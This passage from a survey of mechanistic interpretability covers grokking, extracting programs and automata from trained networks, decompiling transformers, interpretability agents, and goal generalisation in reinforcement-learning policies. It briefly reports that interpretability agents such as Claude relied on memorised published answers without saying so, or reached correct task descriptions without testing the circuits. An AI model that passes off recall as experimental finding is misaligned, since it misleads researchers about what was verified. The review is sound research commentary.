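Schiffman's cores from three transformers trained on addition modulo 53 all work by rotation, but with different frequencies. With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 long after accuracy had become perfect, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed small. Weight decay causes this growth because it penalises squared weights, which favours spreading the same total over more of them: a single weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, whereas four weights of ¼ add only ¼. A list of key frequencies may therefore describe one moment in training rather than a settled algorithm.

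Schiffman also found a single direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural in six language models, with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. Reversing it made the models choose the wrong form. This shows that the models share a variable, but it has only two values, so they had little room to differ. They could still have computed it by different steps.

### Predicting the destination before training

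All of these comparisons examine networks after training. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, instead calculate in advance where the embeddings of a network trained on a group should end up. From the group's multiplication table, they derive the part of the input space that belongs to each irreducible representation (one that cannot be split into smaller ones). They require that the chosen representations together distinguish every element of the group, and that the embedding contain the whole of each chosen representation's part. They call the smallest space that meets both requirements the target subspace. For S<sub>5</sub>, it has 16 of 120 dimensions, and either of two representations gives a space of this size.

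In ordinary training on S<sub>5</sub>, the median network took 64,050 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. When Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings and output weights to the target subspace from the start, the median was 150 steps, and the network reached that accuracy before it had fitted its training examples. The subspace's small size alone does not explain the speedup, because networks confined to a random 16-dimensional subspace could not fit the training set. Networks also learned faster the closer they started to the target subspace. A curve fitted only to networks that started closer than usual predicted 63,158 steps for ordinary training, an error of 1.4%.

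The calculation also predicts failures. A network with access only to whether each rearrangement is even or odd can narrow the answer to 60 rearrangements but cannot distinguish among them, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1/60. This limit is a theorem, and in experiments, trained networks come within 3% of such limits on average across 157 restricted set-ups.

Jeong and colleagues tested whether approaching the target subspace causes generalisation by pausing ordinary runs at step 5,000 and rotating their embeddings towards it. The rotated runs generalised 2.4 times sooner than the same runs left alone, while runs given an equally large rotation in a random direction generalised 1.1 times sooner. This agrees with Howe's evidence that much of the delay before generalisation is the time the right features take to form.

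For these tasks, researchers can predict which features a network needs, and roughly how long training will take to find them from a given start, without examining a trained network. They cannot yet predict the algorithm, because the target subspace limits what the embeddings may contain but does not determine how the neurons combine it. The same 16 dimensions could support either matrix multiplication or coset neurons. The theory also does not predict which of the two tied representations a network will learn. All 20 ordinary runs learned the same one, for unknown reasons, though a small push at the start could reverse this. Eight of those runs generalised fully even though they ended with only 33 to 57% of their embedding in the target subspace, so the prediction describes a tendency more than a fixed end point.

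The method also needs a known multiplication table and inputs given as separate symbols. The construction would not apply if the network first had to recognise the elements, for example from images. The target subspace is undefined for a task with no algebraic structure.

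## Turning trained networks into programs automatically

Researchers extracted the algorithms described so far by hand. Attempts to automate this work began before anyone had described grokking, with recurrent networks that classify sequences as acceptable or unacceptable. Later methods output Python code or translate a transformer into a program of a few lines.

### Finite automata from recurrent networks

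A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state, and it accepts a sequence if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. Two states are enough to check whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s, because a 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. A recurrent network also updates a state with each symbol, but its state is a list of real numbers with practically unlimited possible values. Extracting an automaton means grouping those values into a few states so that the automaton gives the same answers as the network.

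One early method divided each hidden unit's range of values into equal intervals and treated each combination of intervals as a possible state. A network with 50 hidden units and two intervals per unit has 2<sup>50</sup> possible states. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried this method in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) and often got automata with more than 60,000 states. They replaced the fixed intervals with L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton through two kinds of query.

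A membership query tests whether the network accepts a given sequence by running the network on it. L\* assigns two prefixes to the same state unless it finds a continuation that makes the network accept one and reject the other. Answering an equivalence query requires determining whether the proposed automaton agrees with the network on every sequence and, if it doesn't, finding a counterexample.

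Nobody can check that the proposed automaton matches the network on every sequence, so Weiss and colleagues compared it with a second automaton that approximates the network and whose states are regions of the network's hidden-state space. A search program follows sequences through both automata, one symbol at a time. If two sequences end in the same region but in different states of the proposed automaton, the two automata must classify some continuation of one of those sequences differently. Running the network on that continuation shows which automaton is wrong. If it is the proposed one, L\* uses the continuation as a counterexample to revise it; otherwise, a classifier splits the region.

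The method recovered the right automaton for each of seven small languages that are standard tests in this research, taking under two seconds per language. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata, and the method recovered exactly the intended language from 36 of them within 30 seconds.

The method breaks down when a network has not learned a simple rule. One network classified email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples, but within seconds the search found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. L\* requires the automaton to reproduce every such quirk, so the automaton had grown to 134 states and was still growing when time ran out, yet it did little better than chance on the training examples. The method is still useful for finding mistakes that test sets miss, but it failed to explain this network.

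L\* builds the automaton's states from the network's outputs and uses the network's hidden state only to look for counterexamples. The automaton therefore resembles the programs that researchers fit to a policy's behaviour more than it resembles a readout, which would show where the network stores each state.

### From hidden states to Python

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted programs directly from a network's hidden state. Their system, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), trains a recurrent network on a task and converts it to Python without human help.

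MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. It trains five copies of a tiny network from different random starts and enlarges the design until one copy makes no mistakes on a test batch of 65,536 examples. It then tries smaller designs. A single hidden number was enough for 16 of the 62 benchmark tasks, and the most demanding task needed 81.

The weights of even a minimal network usually look random, because changing the coordinates of the hidden state changes the weights but not the outputs. MIPS picks coordinates in which the hidden numbers interact as little as possible, then rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number. For a network that adds up its last five inputs, the program extracted without these steps had variables that started at values such as 198 and 483 and changed by formulas such as −b + e − x + 472. With these steps, five variables held the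 last five inputs and the output was their sum.

Next, MIPS looks for a discrete code in the hidden state. In a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states fall into four tight clusters, as they would if the network were storing two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling the clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11, and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program. If a network stores whole numbers, its hidden states lie on an evenly spaced grid. For example, if a hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel the values 1, 2, 4 and 5.

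With these labels, the network becomes a lookup table from the old state and the input to the new state. MIPS then searches for the simplest formula that reproduces the table. For binary addition, where x and y are the incoming bits, it found:

sum bit = carry XOR x XOR y

new carry = 1 if carry + x + y > 1, otherwise 0

With three bits, XOR gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. To add 3 and 1, the program reads the binary digits in pairs, starting from the right: 1 and 1, then 1 and 0, then 0 and 0. The sum bits are 0, 0 and 1, which is 4 in binary written backwards. Children learn the same method of carrying for decimal numbers. Using verification software and some manual work, Michaud and colleagues proved that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

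The proof covers only the program, not the network it came from. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (Anselmi, 2026) comes closer to a proof about the network. Anselmi trained recurrent networks with as few as two numbers in their hidden state to do binary addition, simplified the trained networks by hand, and proved that the simplified networks are exact automata. Their hidden states stay within separate regions, one for each logical state, however long the numbers being added are.

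MIPS solved 32 of its 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. The comparison was uneven, since GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts and saw only a pair of ten-number lists, while MIPS trained its networks on thousands of examples at every step. It is also out of date, because language models have since become much better at writing code.

MIPS solved running addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8, and binary addition but not addition in bases 3 to 7. Michaud and colleagues identified two main causes of failure. In some networks, the hidden states lie close to a grid, but noise puts a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula fits it. Other networks, including those that picked out the most frequent number, store information in quantities that vary continuously, so there is no grid to find.

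The success rate also depends on a favourable choice of tasks and networks. Michaud and colleagues dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, and MIPS uses the smallest network it can find for each remaining task. Someone who has to explain a particular network, as in the AlgZoo challenge, cannot replace it with a simpler one.

### Decompiling transformers

Transformers have no hidden state that passes from one step to the next, so they need a different kind of program. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in a sequence. The operation *select* determines which positions each position reads from, and *aggregate* averages the values there, so together they correspond to attention. An element-wise operation changes the value at each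 position separately, as a layer of neurons does. In the dialect relevant here, *project* turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

Software could already turn RASP programs into transformers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, starting from small transformers they had trained in the ordinary way.

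Huang and colleagues first rewrite the network as an equivalent program. The vector at each position in a transformer is a sum of contributions that arrived by different routes through the layers. The program gives each route its own variable, expressed in terms of tokens and positions where possible. Layer normalisation rescales each vector according to its own spread, and the rewriting is exact only if a fixed linear operation can replace this step without changing the network's outputs. In practice, they fit the replacement and accept a small change in the outputs.

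The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. For networks that find the most frequent symbol in a string, the program before pruning has 56 lines with one layer and 16,201,616 with four. The method therefore works in stages, deleting groups of lines before it writes out the individual ones. It attaches an adjustable gate to each part and trains as many gates as possible to close while keeping the outputs close to the original. After pruning, both programs had three lines. They average the tokens to get each symbol's share of the string, use the shares as scores, and output the highest-scoring symbol.

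Finally, the method tries to replace each remaining operation with a simple one from a library, such as "same token" or "one position earlier". One network copied a list in which no number appears twice. All of its operations matched the library, and its program, in simplified notation, is:

```
previous = aggregate(select(position == own position - 1), token)
next     = aggregate(select(previous == own token), token)
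scores   = project(next) + preference for the end marker
output   = softmax(scores)
```

Softmax converts scores into probabilities. For the list 14, 23, 6, 9, the first line produces these values:

| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous | start marker | 14 | 23 | 6 |

If the network has just written 23, the second line finds the position where "previous" is 23 and retrieves the token there, 6, which is the correct next number. Special handling of the markers starts the copy, and the preference for the end marker stops it. Researchers call this two-step pattern an induction head, and they had already found it by hand in language models.

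When nothing in the library fits, a person still has to interpret part of the result. In a network that sorts numbers, for example, attention favours the smallest number larger than the current one, and a layer of neurons then turns the blurred output into a single choice. Huang and colleagues worked out what those neurons do by inspecting their effect on sample inputs.

#### Networks that generalise to longer inputs

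Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They tried 11 algorithmic tasks, including sorting, counting and several kinds of copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as balanced brackets nested at most four deep. For each task they kept the network that did best on long inputs. They counted a decompilation as a success if the program and the network gave the same answers throughout at least 90% of inputs.

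| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled | Did not generalise | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were copying with repeated symbols, parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) and binary addition. The contrast also appeared within a single training run of a copying network. After 1,400 steps, the network was 99.9% accurate at the lengths it had trained on but only 81% accurate on the longest inputs, and it could not be turned into a program. By the end of training, it was 99% accurate on the longest inputs and could be turned into a program.

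Huang and colleagues take this as evidence for an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP program can solve. Their results support this only as a tendency. When they trained ten more networks for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, the method decompiled two networks on a task where none of the ten generalised, and only seven on another task where all ten did. For the five formal languages where networks generalised but yielded no program, decompilation failed because a linear operation could not replace layer normalisation. One of these languages was brackets nested up to three deep, although the method succeeded at depths of two, four and 12. It seems unlikely that only the network for depth three lacked a short algorithm, so some failures probably reflect the method's limits.

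A program that fails to match a network on long inputs might still describe what the network does on short ones. Huang and colleagues tested this on six networks that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens and poor on longer ones. When they required a match only on the shorter inputs, they could decompile three of the six.

The 90% threshold is low for some purposes, such as studying rare failures, because a program that passes can still disagree with the network on one input in ten. The program's advantage over an automaton from L\* is that it comes from the network's weights and its lines correspond to particular attention heads and layers. Pruning also shows that these parts are enough to produce most of the network's answers.

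### Finding a circuit and stating an algorithm

Much of the work called automated interpretability only finds circuits, without explaining what their parts compute. Experiments by Huang and colleagues show that a network's circuit and its program don't determine each other. Their ten networks for finding the most frequent symbol had seven different circuits after pruning, all of which gave the same program, while their ten sorting networks had the same circuit but gave two different programs. A circuit also usually applies only to inputs of one form and length, while a program covers inputs of any length.

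*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to automate the search for circuits. The trained policy does the searching, and the network being explained is GPT-2 small, an early language model with about 32,000 connections between its components. Existing methods start a new search for each behaviour, but Khadka trained a single policy to find circuits for many behaviours. A standard ranking method first narrows the connections to 3,000, and the policy then removes more in batches until it stops. Its reward rises as the circuit shrinks and falls steeply if the circuit's predictions move too far from the full model's. Khadka scored the match between the two sets of predictions from 0, for a model with every connection cut, to 1, for identical predictions.

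The policy was trained on 12 behaviours, such as completing "from 1812 to 18" with a later year. After a little further training on each of seven new behaviours, it found circuits that scored between 0.89 and 0.995. Training a policy from scratch for more than twice as long generally produced larger circuits, so some of what the original policy had learned about pruning carried over to the new behaviours.

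However, ACDC, an established method that searches from scratch by testing connections one at a time, found smaller circuits than the policy for nine of ten behaviours. For choosing between "he" and "she", ACDC kept 67 connections, compared with the policy's 390. The policy also used more computation, because its further training took about 40,000 runs of the model per behaviour, while ACDC never needed more than 20,000.

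Without further training, the policy produced circuits containing 42 of the 44 components that earlier researchers had named for six of the new behaviours. This overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because circuits with 480 to 1,175 connections could include a large share of the model's 156 attention heads and neuron layers by chance. Khadka states that MechRL automates the search but not the interpretation of what each component does.

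### Language-model agents as interpreters

Language models can attempt the interpretation as agents, meaning that they run experiments and use the results to decide what to do next. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). They gave it circuits from six published analyses and tools for activation patching and viewing attention, then asked it to explain each component. It made about 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations agreed with the published ones often enough to look competitive.

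Haklay and colleagues then showed why this agreement is poor evidence. One of the circuits was the one GPT-2 uses to work out who receives an object. Claude could list this circuit's attention heads and their roles from memory when asked about it without access to the network, but it never mentioned recognising the task during the experiments. For another circuit, it could guess roughly the right algorithm from the task alone.

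Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with scrambled data to test whether it used the results at all. Its accuracy on the memorised circuit held up until scrambled data made up about 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially. So the agent did not rely on memory alone, though memory may have helped it tolerate the noise.

The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head a "previous-token" head, but in 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Scoring only the final answer also doesn't measure how the agent reached it. Claude scored about as well as the agent when it was given a fixed set of results in a single request and could not run more experiments.

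As a partial remedy, Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used such exchanges to score groupings of heads from −1 to 1. For the memorised circuit in GPT-2 small, random groupings averaged −0.28, the agent's averaged 0.03, and the experts' scored 0.21. This tests whether the agent has grouped the right heads together, but not whether the description of the group is correct.

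#### A benchmark with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of memorised answers by using 84 small transformers built from RASP programs. Because the programs are known, the role of each of the 163 components is also known. The paper's agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and designs an intervention to test the proposal, with up to three attempts. It then chooses one of five labels for the component, describes its role in words, and says what task the whole circuit performs.

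| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common label would be right 44% of the time, so the label scores are less impressive than they look. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best models were well below the maximum score. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now, especially where crashing code caused the failures.

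Most of the models' first hypotheses followed from what they had observed. The models had more trouble testing these hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code for weaker tests, some of which left part of the hypothesis unchecked.

Yet an agent could often score well without testing. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, Gemini's accuracy on the task fell from 83% to 69%, and GPT-5.4's fell only from 63% to 60%. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the sample inputs and outputs without loading the network. A correct description of the task is therefore poor evidence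 that an agent has understood the circuit.

This weakness mattered more in a naturally trained model. Khan and colleagues gave three of the agents a ten-component circuit that Meta's language model Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Some of the components reflect the answer in their activity but have little effect on it. People judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. They judged six of GPT-5.4's correct and three partly correct. Gemini, which had been best at identifying tasks on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a component that only reflected the answer for one that helped produce it.

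## What must hold for these methods to work on policies

The clearest successes so far, by hand or by program, are with networks that answer a question and stop. To argue that the same methods will work on a policy, one needs four premises:

1. The network uses a compact procedure, one that takes much less space to describe than a list of its answers.
2. The analyst has units, such as neurons or waves, in which that procedure is short.
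3. The inputs tested cover those the network will meet.
4. The tests separate the procedure from others that agree on those inputs.

Modular addition meets the first three conditions almost perfectly. The procedure is compact. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as rotation on several circles at different speeds. The units are Fourier waves, and Nanda and colleagues could run all 12,769 possible inputs. Their ablations also ruled out a lookup table, but the later argument over the clock and pizza algorithms shows that even here the tests did not rule out some rival procedures.

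A policy might meet none of these four conditions. Nanda raised most of these worries himself in *200 COP in MI*, part of his list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability. He asked whether agents trained by reinforcement learning model their environment or are "a big bundle of learned heuristics". Their training has no fixed set of examples, because whether an action is good depends on what the agent will do afterwards. He also guessed that training leaves behind "vestigial organs", circuits that helped early on but are now obsolete.

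He replied that these agents are still neural networks, so the same kinds of technique should work on them, though he expected the job to be harder and noted that his expertise was in language models. He is right that the tools can be applied, since anyone can ablate a neuron in a policy. But the result may not be short, and more than one readout may fit. The objection is also too broad, because none of the premises involves reward, and a network trained to predict text can also fail to meet them.

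### A compact procedure or many heuristics

Addition in language models is a useful test of whether large networks use compact procedures, because two teams studied largely the same models and reached seemingly conflicting conclusions.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four language models addition, subtraction, multiplication and division prompts, such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find the circuit responsible for the answers, then replaced all activations outside it with their averages. The circuit kept 96% of the model's performance. A few attention heads carry the numbers to the last position, where neurons in the later layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of the total) were enough.

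Most of these neurons seemed to follow simple rules. One fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. The team's program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule, though it counted any overlap above 60% between neuron and rule as a match. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorised answers or a proper algorithm.

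Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77% and 98% of them right. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that each model represents a number a as a helix, which combines a straight line with four circles:

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with a cosine and a sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

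Here C is a fitted matrix. The circle with T = 10 gives the last digit, the one with T = 2 distinguishes odd from even, and the one with T = 100 gives a rough size. To test the formula, they used its output in place of the real activations for a in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. This raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary with the same nine dimensions.

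In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last position, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Replacing the inputs of the important neurons with fitted waves preserved about 75% of performance. However, they could not isolate how the neurons combine two helices into one, which is the step that would establish that the model adds angles. Their evidence is therefore much better for the variables than for the algorithm.

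The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that fires for even numbers is responding to the circle with T = 2, and a neuron that fires for a range of results could be responding to a slow wave. Such rules can also combine systematically. For 226 − 68, the range from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. If another neuron promotes even results, 16 remain, and if a third promotes results that leave 3 when divided by 5, only 158, 168 and 178 remain. A second, overlapping range can then pick out 158. This resembles how McCracken and colleagues think networks intersect approximate cosets in modular addition. The remaining dispute is whether the rules form one reusable procedure or a loose collection.

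*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that Llama 3.1 8B reuses the same neurons for different kinds of addition. A set of 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, adds numbers in questions about plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into groups, each handling one period. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. After the relevant activations from month questions were copied into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

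The model adds in base 10, although it represents months on a circle of 12 that could be mistaken for part of the calculation. The team could not find that circle at the position and layer where the sum forms. To steer the answers, the researchers had to set the waves to ten times their usual size, which suggests that parts of the network beyond the 28 neurons also contribute.

These models therefore seem to contain a compact step within a messier computation, and a policy could easily be similar. Researchers have recovered much of a planning procedure from a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but other policies may not contain such a procedure.

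### Units in which the procedure is short

A compact procedure can look very long when it is described in the wrong units, as multiplication did until Nguyen reordered the numbers. Neurons, the most obvious units, may be the wrong ones because many of them appear to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a combination of neurons, with the combinations overlapping.

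Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations as sums of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. The other is to train the original network with most of its weights held at zero, so that few connections remain to trace. This produces compact circuits, but they explain only the network trained that way. Explaining an existing policy would still require showing that it works like its sparse replacement.

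Checking whether an autoencoder has found the right features is difficult because nobody knows what the right ones are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a test case in which the units are known. Their small language model has 8,192 neurons in each neuron layer, but only eight can be active at a time, so its activations are sparse, not its weights. When another model used short descriptions of these neurons to predict which passages would activate them, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary network of equal ability and 50% for guessing.

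The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the layers, setting the number of features and the number active to the correct values. The average similarity between its features and the true units was only 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, scored 0.71. Imitating the layer's computation therefore recovered the units better than only reconstructing its result, but neither method recovered them fully. *Methodological disaster zone* adds that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

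*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers gave up too soon on interpreting individual neurons. Cammarata helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. In one famous image network, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense, but 99 to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

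For the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. He estimated that about 90% have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He argues that many apparent mixtures are natural extensions of one function. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He admits that the percentages depend on what counts as one function and on how weak an activation can be and still be included.

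*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, reports measurements from a related model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neurons would fire in a passage, when the comparison was random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some individual neurons do serve unrelated functions.

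Replies have questioned how far this result extends. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 models of different sizes and found that larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objected that the result depends on which texts Goodfire sampled, and asked for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model must learn on the spot.

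Shone and Dunlap (2026) partly agree with Cammarata. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts. In *Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but steer a model about as well as trained methods.

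Cammarata has made a good case that single neurons are easier to describe than most researchers believed. But a computation that involves 286,000 neurons per token is far too long to follow even if each neuron can be described, whereas the 28 addition neurons are few enough to study one by one. The evidence comes from image and language models, and in a policy the best units to analyze may change from layer to layer. Nanda suggests thinking of a policy network as parts that turn raw observations into features, parts that decide what to do, and parts that convert the decision into an action.

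### Inputs that a policy chooses for itself

A policy's own actions partly determine what it observes, whereas in modular addition the researcher chooses which pairs the network receives. A robot that always keeps to the middle of a corridor produces almost no data about what it does near the walls. A readout could fit all the recorded data and still be wrong about what the robot does when someone pushes it toward a wall.

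Reward also may not reveal which goal a policy has learned, because several goals can earn the same reward during training. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still played competently but went to the end of the level. It was similarly unclear what goal a policy trained to find cheese in a maze had learned.

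In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this gap by training 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Brown and Young then trained 96 of these agents on a second goal. They put every agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes the agent had never seen. The training reward does not determine which of two new objects an agent should prefer.

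The agents' choices were still predictable. Brown and Young fitted a score for each object, separately for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training also lasted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. Someone who knew only the most recent reward could therefore easily misjudge what an agent would pursue.

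Suppose an agent seeks red crosses according to one readout and anything cross-shaped according to another. The two readouts make the same predictions in every maze that contains only a red cross, so adding more such mazes would not distinguish them. A researcher has to include a maze with, say, a black cross and a red diamond, and therefore has to think of the alternative first.

### Tests that separate rival procedures

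Even well-chosen inputs may not be enough if almost any explanation would pass the tests. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues cite reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against explicit rival hypotheses and stating how uncertain it is.

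A policy that appears to plan ahead may instead have a large set of reactions, and the two explanations may predict different behavior only in states that the policy rarely visits. A probe could also detect variables that the policy no longer uses, because obsolete circuits still encode them. Nanda suggests training a second network to copy the policy's outputs, reverse-engineering the copy, which may be cleaner, and then looking for the same circuits in the original. The last step is essential because the copy could compute the same outputs in a different way.

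### A case that meets the premises

A network trained by reinforcement learning can have a readout as exact as any for arithmetic. The example concerns temporal-difference learning, a standard method for estimating the value of a state, meaning the total future reward to expect from it, with later rewards counting for less. The method describes each state s by a list of numbers φ(s) and estimates its value as w·φ(s), which multiplies each number by a weight in w and adds the results. After the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward R, the method updates w:

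w ← w + α (R + γ w·φ(s′) − w·φ(s)) φ(s)

α sets the step size, and γ, a number below 1, discounts future rewards. The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error. If the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state exceeds the estimate for the current state, the error is positive and the current estimate should rise.

Usually, a training program carries out these updates. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a transformer can carry them out internally while its own weights stay fixed, with one update in each layer. Its input is a table, Z, with a column for each of n observed moves. The column for move j holds φ<sub>j</sub>, then γφ<sub>j+1</sub>, then the reward R<sub>j+1</sub>. A last column holds the description of the state whose value the network should estimate, followed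 by zeros. The transformer uses a simplified form of attention without softmax, and each layer computes

Z ← Z + (1/n) P Z M (ZᵀQZ)

where M stops the network from reading information out of the last column, and P and Q hold the weights. In the simplest version of the construction, these are:

```
P = [ 0  0  0 ]        Q = [ −αI  αI  0 ]
    [ 0  0  0 ]            [  0    0  0 ]
    [ 0  0  1 ]            [  0    0  0 ]
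```

The three rows and columns of blocks correspond to the three parts of each input column, and I is the identity matrix. Because P has only one nonzero entry, each layer changes only the bottom row of the table. Q determines how much column i changes column j, which is α φ<sub>i</sub>·(γφ<sub>j+1</sub> − φ<sub>j</sub>) times the bottom entry of column i. The bottom entry of each observed move starts as its reward and, after every layer, equals that move's current temporal-difference error. The bottom entry of the last column equals minus the estimated value. The layers therefore carry out

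w<sub>l+1</sub> = w<sub>l</sub> + (α/n) Σ<sub>j</sub> (R<sub>j+1</sub> + γ w<sub>l</sub>·φ<sub>j+1</sub> − w<sub>l</sub>·φ<sub>j</sub>) φ<sub>j</sub>

starting from w<sub>0</sub> = 0. This is the ordinary update averaged over all the observed moves. The table never contains w itself, only the errors and the estimate that follow from it.

Suppose there is a single state, with φ = 1, that always pays a reward of 1, and let γ = 0.5 and α = 1. The true value is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2. Each observed move has the column (1, 0.5, 1), and the last column is (1, 0, 0). The bottom row then changes as follows:

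| Layers completed | Error for each move | Bottom of last column | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −1.75 | 1.75 |

Wang and colleagues then checked whether training produces these weights. They trained a three-layer transformer, with the same P and Q in every layer, on 4,000 randomly generated tasks, and repeated this from 30 random starts. They let every entry of P and Q change and trained only for good value estimates. The bottom-right entry of P grew, the two blocks of Q approached −I and I, and all other entries of both matrices stayed near zero. The learned weights match the expected ones up to an overall scale, which doesn't matter because the network uses only the product of P and Q.

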